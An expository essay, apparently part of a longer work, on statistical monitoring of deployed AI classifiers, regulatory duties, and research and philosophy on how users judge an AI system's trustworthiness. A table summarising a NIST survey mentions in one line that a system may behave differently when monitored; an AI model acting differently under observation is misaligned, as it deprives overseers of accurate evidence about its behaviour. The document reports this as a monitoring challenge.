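Let *p* be the chance that the next output is wrong, given everything that has happened so far. The average factor by which the evidence changes is

2p + (23/24)(1 − p) = 23/24 + (25/24)p

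This equals 1 at *p* = 0.04 and is below 1 at any lower error rate. So while the error rate is at most 4%, the expected value of the evidence never exceeds its starting value of 1.

Now suppose the hospital freezes the evidence as soon as it reaches 20. Freezing replaces the later factors with 1, so the expected value still cannot exceed 1. After any number *n* of outputs, the frozen evidence is at least 20 if there has been an alarm and more than zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least 20 times the probability of an alarm:

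1 ≥ expected evidence ≥ 20 × P(alarm within n outputs)

P(alarm within n outputs) ≤ 1/20 = 5%

The bound is the same for every *n*, so it also covers the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the hospital keeps checking. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the error rate is above 4%. If the rate is 4% or lower, the bets are at best fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20.

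#### How long the alarm takes

When the error rate is higher, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of p × ln 2 + (1 − p) × ln(23/24) per output. Dividing ln 20 by this gives the approximate wait. In the year with the failing detector, the classifier's error rate was 22%:

ln 20 / (0.22 × ln 2 + 0.78 × ln(23/24)) ≈ 3.00 / 0.119 ≈ 25 outputs

At an error rate of 8%, the same formula gives about 184 outputs. The real averages are slightly higher because the evidence usually overshoots 20.

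Small increases are much harder to detect. At 6%, detection takes about 1,900 outputs. Between 4% and 5.8%, the evidence tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. The accident at Anthropic involving 0.8% of requests would have fallen in this range. A hospital that wants to detect such changes can use factors that compare 4% with 5%, but it will then react more slowly to large changes.

The 4% is an estimate, and the hospital's original record was compatible with error rates from 3.0% to 5.4%. If the true rate had been 5.4%, the test would raise the alarm about half the time even though nothing had changed. Clusters of errors can also set it off. If one bad scan makes the next more likely to be bad, the chance of an error is sometimes far above 4%, even when the yearly average is not. The hospital may well want to know about such a cluster.

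### Control charts and newer tests

The test raises an alarm fastest when the error rate is high from the start. During a long good period the evidence shrinks, typically to about two millionths after 1,000 outputs at an error rate of 4%. If the detector then fails, the evidence has to grow from that level, and the alarm takes about 135 outputs instead of 25.

The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial use, deals with this problem by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is equivalent to starting a new test at every output and raising the alarm when any of these tests reaches the threshold. With so many tests, a false alarm will come eventually, so the guarantee is instead that the average number of outputs before a false alarm is at least the threshold. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 outputs, so the hospital needs a much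 higher one, such as 20,000.

An older and simpler control chart counts errors in batches. If the hospital grades 100 outputs a week, it expects 4 errors, with a standard deviation of about 2. It could raise the alarm at 10 errors, about three standard deviations above the average.

| Method | False alarms at an error rate of 4% | Outputs before the alarm at 22% | Outputs before the alarm at 8% |
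|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test, change at the start | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 25 | 184 |
| Sequential test, change after 1,000 outputs | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 135 | 990 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 20,000 | On average after 20,000 outputs or more | 83 | 608 |
| Weekly chart, alarm at 10 errors in 100 | On average after about 14,600 outputs | 100 | 360 |

The CUSUM figure for the interval between false alarms is a guaranteed minimum. The true average would be considerably longer, so a lower threshold would often be enough. The weekly chart detects the small increase surprisingly well. It can be kept by hand, but a hospital that uses it won't learn that a detector has failed until the end of the week.

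All four rows treat the original error rate of 4% as known, but Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty about it. To set the limit for an alarm, they calculate an upper bound for the original error rate from the original record and add the largest increase the user will tolerate. As new graded answers arrive, they update a lower bound for the current error rate and raise the alarm when it passes the limit. If the hospital's upper bound is 5.4% and it tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound exceeds 7.4%. The lower bound is valid at all times at once, so the hospital can check it as often as it likes. A version of the method works even when the error rate drifts from case to case, but it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which responds only gradually to a sudden change.

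The method is meant not to raise an alarm over harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits and fed them to a network trained on clean ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently cause a harmful rise in errors, but moving them within the picture did, even though it looks like the mildest change to a human.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores how unusual each new graded case is compared with earlier ones, for instance by the size of the prediction error. If nothing has changed, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the earlier scores. The method bets against this, like the gambler above, and a growing fortune is evidence of a shift.

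An ordinary test of this kind also raises the alarm when patients become younger and easier to diagnose. WATCH therefore estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second test looks only at the inputs. If both tests raise the alarm, the inputs have likely changed too much for the weighting to handle. If only the weighted test does, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed. In an experiment with pictures, the ordinary test raised the alarm when fewer than half of them had changed slightly in brightness, while WATCH did so only when 70% were severely altered.

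Prinster and colleagues found that their test, WATCH, detected concept shifts more than three times faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. On medical spending data, WATCH took an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the other test. The advantage was much smaller between versions of the tests that, like CUSUM, allow occasional false alarms. The average delays on the three data sets were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the other test.

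The two methods also have different uses. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether errors have increased by more than a set amount, which a hospital usually wants to know before it withdraws a product. WATCH is better suited to early warning and to finding out what kind of change has happened. With either method, the hospital still has to investigate, as described under corrupted inputs, to find out whether a fault lies in the classifier or in the scans.

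### When correct answers come late or never

These tests rely on graded outputs, so slow grading delays the alarm. If the hospital takes 100 scans a day and diagnoses arrive after five days, the classifier will read 500 more scans before the hospital can grade the answer that triggers the alarm. For some outputs, the correct answer never arrives. The hospital can still monitor the scans and the classifier's confidence, which are available immediately.

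#### Testing the inputs for drift

The simplest drift test compares recent inputs with those in the record. In the hospital's record, 20% of the scans came from the bedside, so the hospital would expect 40 of the latest 200 to come from there, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If 60 do, chance is an unlikely explanation. Hospitals can run similar tests on patients' ages, the brightness of the images or the features that a network computes from the images.

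If the classifier is still right on 98% of standing scans and 88% of bedside scans, the hospital can estimate the new accuracy without grading anything. With 30% of scans from the bedside, the accuracy would be 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 88%, or 95%.

With enough data, drift tests detect trivial differences. Among 100,000 scans, a rise in the share taken at the bedside from 20% to 20.5% is a change of four standard deviations, but it would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. A hospital that investigated every such alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

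#### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The classifier's confidence may be a better guide to harm. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. The method uses graded examples to choose a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy as the share of new examples whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

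Suppose the hospital's classifier gives finely graded confidence levels, and 960 of the 1,000 scans in the record have a confidence above 71%. Since 960 answers were correct, the hospital sets the threshold at 71%. If only 900 of the next 1,000 scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The estimate requires the number of scans above the threshold to keep matching the number of correct answers as the scans change, but the most confident answers need not be the correct ones.

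Garg and colleagues tested the method on several datasets with altered images, new subgroups and newly gathered examples, and found it two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. But it depends on a classifier's confidence falling when its accuracy does. Ovadia and colleagues found that networks often remain confident on unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier's confidence were 96% for every scan, the method would give no warning of a drop in accuracy.

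#### Why every such method needs assumptions

Suppose the classifier labels 300 of 1,000 scans "pneumonia" and is correct for 288 of them. It is also correct for 672 of the other 700, so its accuracy is 96%. The next year, a vaccine prevents 100 of those 288 pneumonia cases, while a new drug injures the lungs of 100 other patients and produces exactly the same shadows.

The hospital now has the same 1,000 images as before, and the classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence. But 100 answers that used to be right are now wrong, so accuracy has fallen from 96% to 86%. A drift test finds nothing, because the images have not changed. Any formula that uses only the images, answers and confidence levels gives the same estimate in both years, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. An estimate of 91%, for example, would be wrong by five points in both.

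More scans or a better formula cannot help, because the data do not differ between the two years. The hospital has to assume that a given scan still indicates what it used to, or check by diagnosing some patients another way. The assumption is reasonable for a broken bone over a few months, but much riskier for a new infectious disease, or for fraud detection, where criminals deliberately make false payments look genuine.

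### Paying experts to check a sample

By grading a random sample of outputs, experts can detect changes both in the scans and in what the scans mean, but the grading takes time. If the classifier reads 1,000 scans a week and a radiologist checks 50 of them without seeing its answers, at five minutes each, the checks take a little over four hours a week.

If the error rate jumps to 22% soon after monitoring starts, the sequential test needs about 25 checked scans, or half a week, to detect the change. By then the classifier has read about 500 scans and made about 90 more errors than it would have at 4%. If the rate rises only to 8%, the test needs about 184 checked scans, which takes almost four weeks, and the classifier makes about 150 extra errors in that time, more than it does after the larger jump.

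Checking 100 scans a week would halve both waits but take another four hours of a radiologist's time every week, even when nothing is wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur and how much an error harms the patient. A hospital could also check many outputs in the first month after an update and fewer later.

In the earlier example, the 200 scans with 80% confidence contained half of the 40 errors. A radiologist who checked only those scans would learn nothing about the other 800, but she can check the less certain group more heavily and weight each group's results by its share of all scans. With the best division of her time, she would need about 11% fewer checks for an equally precise estimate. The saving is small because the classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

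User complaints are easier to collect, and they helped Anthropic isolate its faults. But they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because people who receive a plausible wrong answer may not realize it is wrong.

### The state of practice and the law

NIST published a survey of these difficulties in March 2026. For the document, numbered NIST AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own problems:

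| Category | Question | A problem that the survey names |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers are late, costly or missing |
| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Little is known about how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when monitored |
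| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations look for breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Measures of benefit are undeveloped |

For functionality, the workshop participants also asked how to set a baseline and how far performance must fall before someone acts. The hospital's test uses 4% for the first and 20 for the second, but there is no formula for choosing either number. They were also unsure how to tell when a model has become out of date.

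Some problems affect every category. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and companies have little incentive to publish their incidents. Firms that build products on someone else's model often cannot see what has changed inside it. Human review is expensive and may not keep pace as a system gains users, while detailed logs can expose private conversations. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and there is also no agreement on who should do the monitoring.

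The survey collects the views of people who work on these systems and does not measure how common each problem is. It mainly covers generative AI, where the difficulties are greater than for an X-ray classifier. A hospital can usually find out whether a patient had pneumonia, but a company may have no agreed way to decide whether a chatbot's advice was good.

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

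Article 72 requires providers to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risks and to follow a written plan. They must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, from the organisations that use it or from other sources, and check that it still complies with the Act. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, a sample size or an interval between checks.

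The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

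## How users judge a system from its record

The instructions for a classifier may list an accuracy of 96%, and the hospital may grade a sample of the classifier's answers every week. A doctor still has to decide how much to rely on it, and she will probably judge by the cases she remembers. Her estimate of how trustworthy the classifier is is called its perceived trustworthiness, and it can be wrong even when the hospital's record is right.

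### Ferrario's account of justified confidence

The philosopher Andrea Ferrario asks when such an estimate is justified. He sketched an answer in *Through the Sands of Time* (2023) and developed it in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024). On his account, a system's actual trustworthiness depends on properties such as accuracy, fairness and safety, which designers select to suit the intended use. These properties change after release, so actual trustworthiness changes too.

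Perceived trustworthiness also varies over time and between users. Ferrario treats it as a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that the system is trustworthy. This differs from confidence in a single answer. A doctor could be 99% sure that a classifier meets its standard while knowing that the standard allows one wrong answer in twenty.

To define a correct credence, Ferrario imagines that a manufacturer installs many copies of a system and sets a minimum level of trustworthiness. At any later time, each copy has some objective probability *r* of still meeting that level. A user's credence *c* is "vindicated" if it equals *r*. Since a user could be right by luck, Ferrario also requires her credence to be justified, meaning that it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce credences close to the objective probabilities. One way to score a process is to average 1 −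 |*c* − *r*| over many users or occasions.

This definition applies a theory that Weng Hong Tang examined in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016). Reliabilists judge a process by how often the beliefs it produces are true. But a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so they need a substitute for truth. Ferrario uses a match between the credence and the objective probability.

Tang himself rejects this version. He imagines Jack, who knowingly tells the truth 60% of the time and lies otherwise. The objective probability that any given statement of Jack's is true is either 1 or 0. Someone who knows only Jack's habits seems justified in being 60% confident of each statement, yet 0.6 never matches the objective probability. The same objection may apply to the hospital. Suppose each copy of the classifier either meets the standard today or does not, and a doctor knows only that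 60% of copies meet it. Her 60% confidence could never match the objective probability for her own copy. Ferrario avoids this by treating a copy's success as a chance event, like radioactive decay, but that treatment is debatable for a copy whose accuracy is already fixed.

Tang prefers a theory that looks at the evidence behind a credence. It sets two conditions for a justified credence of *x*:

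1. When people base such a credence on this kind of evidence, the share of cases in which the claim is true is about *x*.
2. The person has no wider body of evidence for which that share would be different.

For example, someone who sees an elephant but remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants fails the second condition. *What is justified credence?* (2018) objects that Tang's theory does not explain why anyone should care about justification, and Haicheng Zhao's *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence* (2022) argues that it does not properly explain how justification comes in degrees.

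### A doctor who sees only successes

Suppose ten hospitals use copies of the same classifier. In five, the copy has a 95% chance of meeting the standard, but in the other five, where the scanners are failing, the chance is 15%. Patients whom the classifier wrongly clears always go elsewhere for treatment, so the doctors hear only about its successes, and one doctor in each hospital becomes 95% confident that the copy there meets the standard.

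Five of the ten credences match the objective probability exactly, and the average score is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.2)/10, or 0.6. Half is not a high proportion, so on Ferrario's account none of the ten doctors is justified, including the five whose confidence happens to be correct. That seems right. But if all ten hospitals had good scanners, every credence would match and the same process would look reliable, even though no doctor could have discovered a bad copy. The verdict depends on which cases are counted, as it did with Roxanne's fuel gauge. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Tang's theory also faces it, and he does not claim to have fully solved it.

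Tang's theory is more useful for finding the doctors' mistake. If they never hear about failures, a run of successes is equally likely with a good copy and a bad one, so it should not change their confidence. Across the ten hospitals, the average chance of a good copy is 55%, which does not justify 95% confidence. A doctor who remembers that the patients she sends home rarely come back also has wider evidence that should have warned her.

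To judge whether a doctor's confidence in a system is justified, someone must know how trustworthy the system actually is, and Ferrario says this is generally unknown after release. Designers can estimate it beforehand through extensive testing, but a doctor cannot run thousands of tests before each decision. Ferrario suggests that the doctor could use certificates from auditors or summaries of other users' assessments, though these are also estimates and go out of date. The hospital's weekly sample gives a current estimate of accuracy. To estimate trustworthiness as a whole, the hospital would also have to measure properties such as fairness and security and decide how much each one counts. In an experiment, researchers can set a system's accuracy themselves, and Ferrario proposes testing users on systems that stay stable, degrade slowly or degrade quickly.

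### Experiments on stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with online workers in the United States. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers measured how often participants who disagreed with the model switched to its answer.

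The first experiment had 1,994 participants, who all saw the same predictions from the model. Some received no information about its accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Those who read 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often, while a figure of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no figure. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching (η² = 0.061). Halfway through the 40 tasks, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was 80%. In the second half, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect.

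Participants may have given the feedback too much weight. A model with 90% accuracy would get 16 or fewer answers right out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the stated figure. The earlier test covered 500 people and should have counted for far more if the new cases resembled the old ones. But participants couldn't be sure that they did, which is a good reason to give the new results some extra weight.

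In the second experiment, 757 participants read that a model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then received feedback showing that it had got 55% or 100% of 20 answers right. After the 55% feedback, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. This was reasonable, because a model with 90% accuracy would do that badly on 20 answers less than once in 10,000 attempts. After the 100% feedback, however, participants who had read 60% still switched to the model's answer less often than those who had read 90%, although a model with 60% accuracy would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 attempts.

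The third experiment varied the feedback given to 1,042 participants but kept the later predictions identical. The feedback significantly affected how often participants switched to the model's prediction, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In a further analysis of the first two experiments, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compare the model's score with their own and rely on the model more if it did better, unless its score fell far short of its stated accuracy.

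### A few confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a system's stated confidence is misleading for a short time. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the result.

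For the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right. A second group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and correctly judged whether an answer was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group.

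A third group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence instead of the five confident mistakes. Its members also bet less than the control group, though the effect was smaller than in the second group, even though their system was slightly more accurate than the control group's, with an expected 72.5% of answers right. After the five misleading answers, all three groups saw answers of the same quality, but the control group gained 5.2 cents per question, the third group 4.2 and the second group 4.0.

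The number of confident mistakes also mattered. One mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, a difference that could be due to chance. After nine mistakes, participants earned 118 cents over the remaining questions, compared with 207 cents after none. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved again after question 40, but their bets hardly rose.

The experiments produced about 18,000 bets over roughly 300 sessions, which averaged 6.7 minutes each. They show that trust can stay low for 45 questions, but a doctor who uses a classifier for months might recover her trust or lose it in other ways.

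### Why users rarely see a fair sample

Participants in these experiments received accurate feedback on every answer or on the model's overall score, but a doctor may never learn what happened to the patients she sent home. Users can miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes research in which non-experts often accepted wrong labels as valid, which made the system seem more accurate than it was.

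Users who have to correct a system's errors may trust it less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than participants who did not (η² = 0.049). Changes in the system's accuracy had no significant effect on trust.

Feedback can also come too late. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. One, who leads development at a company whose software plans airline crews' work, found AI most valuable for repairing a schedule during a disruption, when results are known within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, when results take weeks.

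### Trust as an end to monitoring

A user's own checks are another source of evidence, but she may make fewer of them as her trust grows. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), build on a view that makes this part of what trust is. To trust someone, on this view, is to be willing to rely on them with little or no monitoring. Ferrario and Loi distinguish four physicians by how much they check an AI system and whether they have a justified belief in its trustworthiness:

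| | Little checking | Much checking |
|---|---|---|
| Justified belief | A trained physician who has learned the system's error patterns | A careful physician who considers the system trustworthy only under supervision |
| No justified belief | An enthusiast who relies on colleagues' praise or a convenient interface | A newcomer who has never used the system |

Only the trained physician trusts the system in the full sense, because her justified belief is why she checks so little. A physician who skips checks because she has no time does not have this trust, so the amount of checking alone is a poor measure of trust.

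However, once the trained physician has good reason to trust a classifier, she may check too few of its answers to notice if it gets worse. Suppose she receives 50 answers a week from a classifier with an error rate of 4%. If she checks them all, she finds about two errors a week. Once she trusts the classifier and checks only one answer in ten, she finds about one error every five weeks. If the error rate then doubles to 8%, she finds about two errors every five weeks, still far fewer than at the start. Unless she allows for her reduced checking, she will think the classifier has improved.

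Ferrario and Loi offer a conceptual analysis and do not predict how physicians behave. The experiments by Yin and Dhuliawala could not have detected a lapse in checking, because participants received feedback without having to check anything. If someone other than the doctor grades the hospital's weekly sample, the sample guards against such a lapse however much the doctor trusts the classifier. Patients also have an interest in the doctor's checks because, as Ferrario and Loi point out, the public can trust AI in medicine only if it trusts physicians not to trust the AI completely.

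### Eight right answers out of ten

The development lead in the study by Bosch and colleagues also described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Even if most outputs are right, a user who has no reliable way to tell which ones are wrong cannot safely use any of them. The problem matters to his company, where AI generates 22% of the production code.

Suppose a programmer needs ten pieces of code, each of which would take her an hour to write. An AI system writes all ten, but two are wrong and she does not know which. If checking a piece takes 15 minutes, she spends 150 minutes on checks and 120 on rewriting the two bad pieces, for a total of 270 minutes instead of the 600 she would need to write everything herself. If a check takes 50 minutes, the total is 620 minutes, and she would have finished sooner without the AI system.

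Raising the system's accuracy from 80% to 90% would save this programmer far less time than having it reliably mark its wrong answers. With nine right answers out of ten and 50-minute checks, she still needs 560 minutes. If the system were right only eight times out of ten but reliably marked the two bad pieces, she would need 120 minutes.

The 18 interviews can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose participants for variety. Another participant dealt with the problem by treating AI as a "genius junior engineer" whose work always needs validation. This is sensible when checking takes little effort, but laborious checks remove much of the benefit of using AI.

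### Which displays of a record help

The simplest display is a single accuracy figure, and people can misread it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a model's help. Stating the model's accuracy increased their trust even when the figure was only 50%. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, stating 50% had almost the same effect as stating nothing. The evidence on single figures is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that stating 60% had little effect, and in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) an accuracy statement combined with guidelines did not significantly increase trust.

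A display can also improve understanding without improving decisions. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to grasp but did not necessarily lead people to rely on it more appropriately. The feedback screen in Yin and colleagues' experiments led participants to respond to the model's recent results, but a score from 20 cases can be unusually good or bad and so mislead them.

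The results of Dhuliawala and colleagues more directly support showing a confidence level with each answer, provided that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Participants whose system consistently did this made better judgements and earned more. Dhuliawala and colleagues also cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which concluded that uncalibrated confidence can improve joint decisions but did not examine how users' trust changes over time.

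A hospital could combine these findings by showing each answer's confidence next to counts from a random check. For an answer with 80% confidence, the screen might read "180 of the last 200 checked answers at this level were right". The doctor would then see a fair sample that does not depend on which patients came back or how often she checks. None of these experiments tested such a display, so the hospital would still need to find out whether it improves doctors' decisions.

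## Whether trustworthiness belongs to the system or to its inputs

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, use the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. At North, 4% of the scans are corrupted. At South, a failing detector has raised the share to 40%. At both hospitals, the classifier is right on 98% of sound scans and 48% of corrupted ones, so its overall accuracy is 96% at North and 78% at South. Whether it is equally trustworthy at both depends on whether trustworthiness belongs to the software, the match between the software and its inputs, the data, or the whole arrangement of people, data and machine.

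### The software

Computational reliabilism, which bases trust in a model's output on the reliability of the process behind it, comes closest to placing trustworthiness in the software. Durán and Formanek set it out for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He calls an algorithm reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs, which is more than a track record of giving them. Just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, a classifier could have a strong propensity to be right before anyone has checked its answers.

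Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so users need signs of it. Durán calls these signs reliability indicators and sorts them into three types:

| Type of indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, validation, a history of successful and failed designs |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, agreement with established theory |
| Social assessment | Debate among specialists, replication, tests by others |

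Durán discusses at length a case that shows why he wants more than accuracy. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used about 1,850 ID photographs to train a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not due simply to overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing the network's answers, because nothing in the study of crime connects criminality with the distance between a person's eyes.

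This example is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network would be right about most people, reliabilism should accept its answers regardless of criminological theory. If it would fail on a larger and more varied set of photographs, as Durán suspects, then the missing theory is a reason to doubt the 0.954 figure, not a separate defect. On that reading, the indicators are evidence about how a system will perform outside its test.

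Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, look beyond the count for a different reason, which is that neural networks sometimes make mistakes no specialist would make. They compare an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements with an AI system that is right in 990. Going only by the count, a simple reliabilist would say that the system's answer is better supported whenever the two disagree. To show why the kind of mistake matters, they borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger recognises pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. One such answer makes people wonder whether Roger knew what a cube was when he got the others right.

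#### The new evil demon problem

A thought experiment about people shows why it is appealing to judge the software alone. A woman reasons as carefully as anyone, but a demon feeds her false experiences. She seems to see a table, concludes that there is one, and is wrong about this and almost everything else. Stewart Cohen used such a case against reliabilism in 1984. The woman's methods rarely lead to the truth in her world, so a simple reliabilist has to call her beliefs unjustified. Yet she reasons no worse than someone with the same experiences in an ordinary world, so it seems unfair to judge the two differently.

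The classifier at South is in a similar position. It processes each image exactly as it does at North, and the extra mistakes come from the detector. According to *The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise, 2017), Alvin Goldman, who developed process reliabilism, replied to the demon case by proposing that a process be scored by its share of true beliefs in the actual world, and that this score apply in every other world. The demon's victim would then get the same credit for trusting her eyes as everyone else. The classifier would likewise be measured on working scanners, and its 98% score would apply at South too.

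This judges the classifier fairly, but 22% of the answers at South are still wrong. Unlike the demon's victim, who cannot discover the deception, the doctors at South can have the detector inspected. They may not think to do so if they hear only that the classifier is as trustworthy as ever.

Durán accepts that an algorithm becomes unreliable if its failures persist, and that it may be reliable only locally, so he does not go as far as Goldman's reply would allow. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, since standards of treatment differ. Durán also adopts the philosopher William Alston's description of a reliable instrument,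 which requires good results "over an appropriate range of cases", so someone has to say which range is appropriate.

### The match between the software and its inputs

Software engineers have a standard way to specify the range of inputs, called an operational profile. In 1993 John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how to construct one. Engineers start with the groups of customers and work down through the users, the system's modes and its functions to individual operations. They estimate how often each operation will occur, and testers draw test cases in the same proportions. The failure rate in the test is then an estimate of the rate that users will experience.

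The classifier is 98% accurate on clean scans and 48% accurate on corrupted ones at both North and South. Its overall reliability is 96% at one hospital and 78% at the other because their operational profiles contain different shares of corrupted scans. Someone who calls the classifier equally trustworthy at both hospitals may be thinking of its accuracy on each type of scan, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of its overall reliability.

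An operational profile still gives only an average for each hospital. South's overall figure of 78% has little relevance to a patient there whose scan came from a working machine.

#### Buijsman's argument for a narrow range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that, for a user who sees only an AI system's answer and believes it, reliability should depend on cases like the one at hand. Over all possible inputs, almost every image classifier is unreliable, because many possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static and most classifiers cannot answer "none of these". Classifiers can also misclassify realistic pictures. When Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles, a network misclassified 97% of the possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

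Even so, Buijsman argues, people can gain justified beliefs from such a classifier when they use it on ordinary pictures. If reliability justifies these beliefs, it cannot be reliability over every possible input. A sceptic who says that nobody should believe a classifier that fails so easily would have to reject systems that outperform people on the cases their makers trained them for.

Defining the process more narrowly, as "believing the classifier about sound scans", would give the same result. But this runs into the generality problem, which came up earlier with Roxanne's fuel gauge. When a doctor at South accepts an answer, her process can be described as believing a computer, believing this classifier, believing it about a bedside scan or believing it on a Tuesday. Each description defines a type of process with its own proportion of true beliefs, and reliabilism does not specify which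 proportion counts.

Buijsman examines several proposed solutions. Juan Comesaña defines the type by the evidence on which a person bases her belief, and Jack Lyons by the steps of her thinking. Both definitions put sound and corrupted scans into the same type, because the doctor sees the same words on the screen and reacts in the same way. James Beebe instead divides a type by every factor that affects the chance of a true belief. This separates sound scans from corrupted ones, but critics have argued that the division continues until one type contains only true beliefs and another only false ones. Every true belief would then come from a perfectly reliable process, so calling a belief reliably formed would add nothing to calling it true.

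Buijsman therefore keeps the broad type but limits the cases used to measure it. Their inputs must differ from the actual one only in small and plausible ways. The cases must also be similar in content, so he counts those in which the system gave this kind of answer and those in which it should have. He adds that the system's success must not be an accident, and that training on similar cases can ensure this.

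Suppose a doctor receives the answer "pneumonia" from a classifier for a bedside scan, and the classifier's record contains 200 similar scans. It answered "pneumonia" for 60 of them, was right 48 times, and missed 12 real cases.

| Cases counted | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 similar scans | 176 | 88% |
| "Pneumonia" answers and missed cases (Buijsman) | 48 of 72 | 67% |
| "Pneumonia" answers only | 48 of 60 | 80% |

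The 88% includes 128 patients whom the classifier correctly cleared, but clearing them is little evidence of its skill at detecting pneumonia. Buijsman counts missed cases because a process that overlooks a disease is not a good detector of it, which makes sense for judging the process. But the doctor already knows that the classifier's answer for this patient was "pneumonia", so the patient cannot be one of the missed cases, and 80% is the better guide to whether she has pneumonia.

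#### How similar is similar enough?

If the range is too small, a method that is right by luck can count as reliable. A pupil who multiplies by adding will get 2 × 2 right, so the method would count as perfect if the range contained only that problem. If the range is too large, it again includes the static and the overturned buses. Buijsman offers no formula for the size. He considers using the training data to set the range, but these can leave out ordinary cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. Using the designers' intentions is no better, because designers may expect too much or too little of a system.

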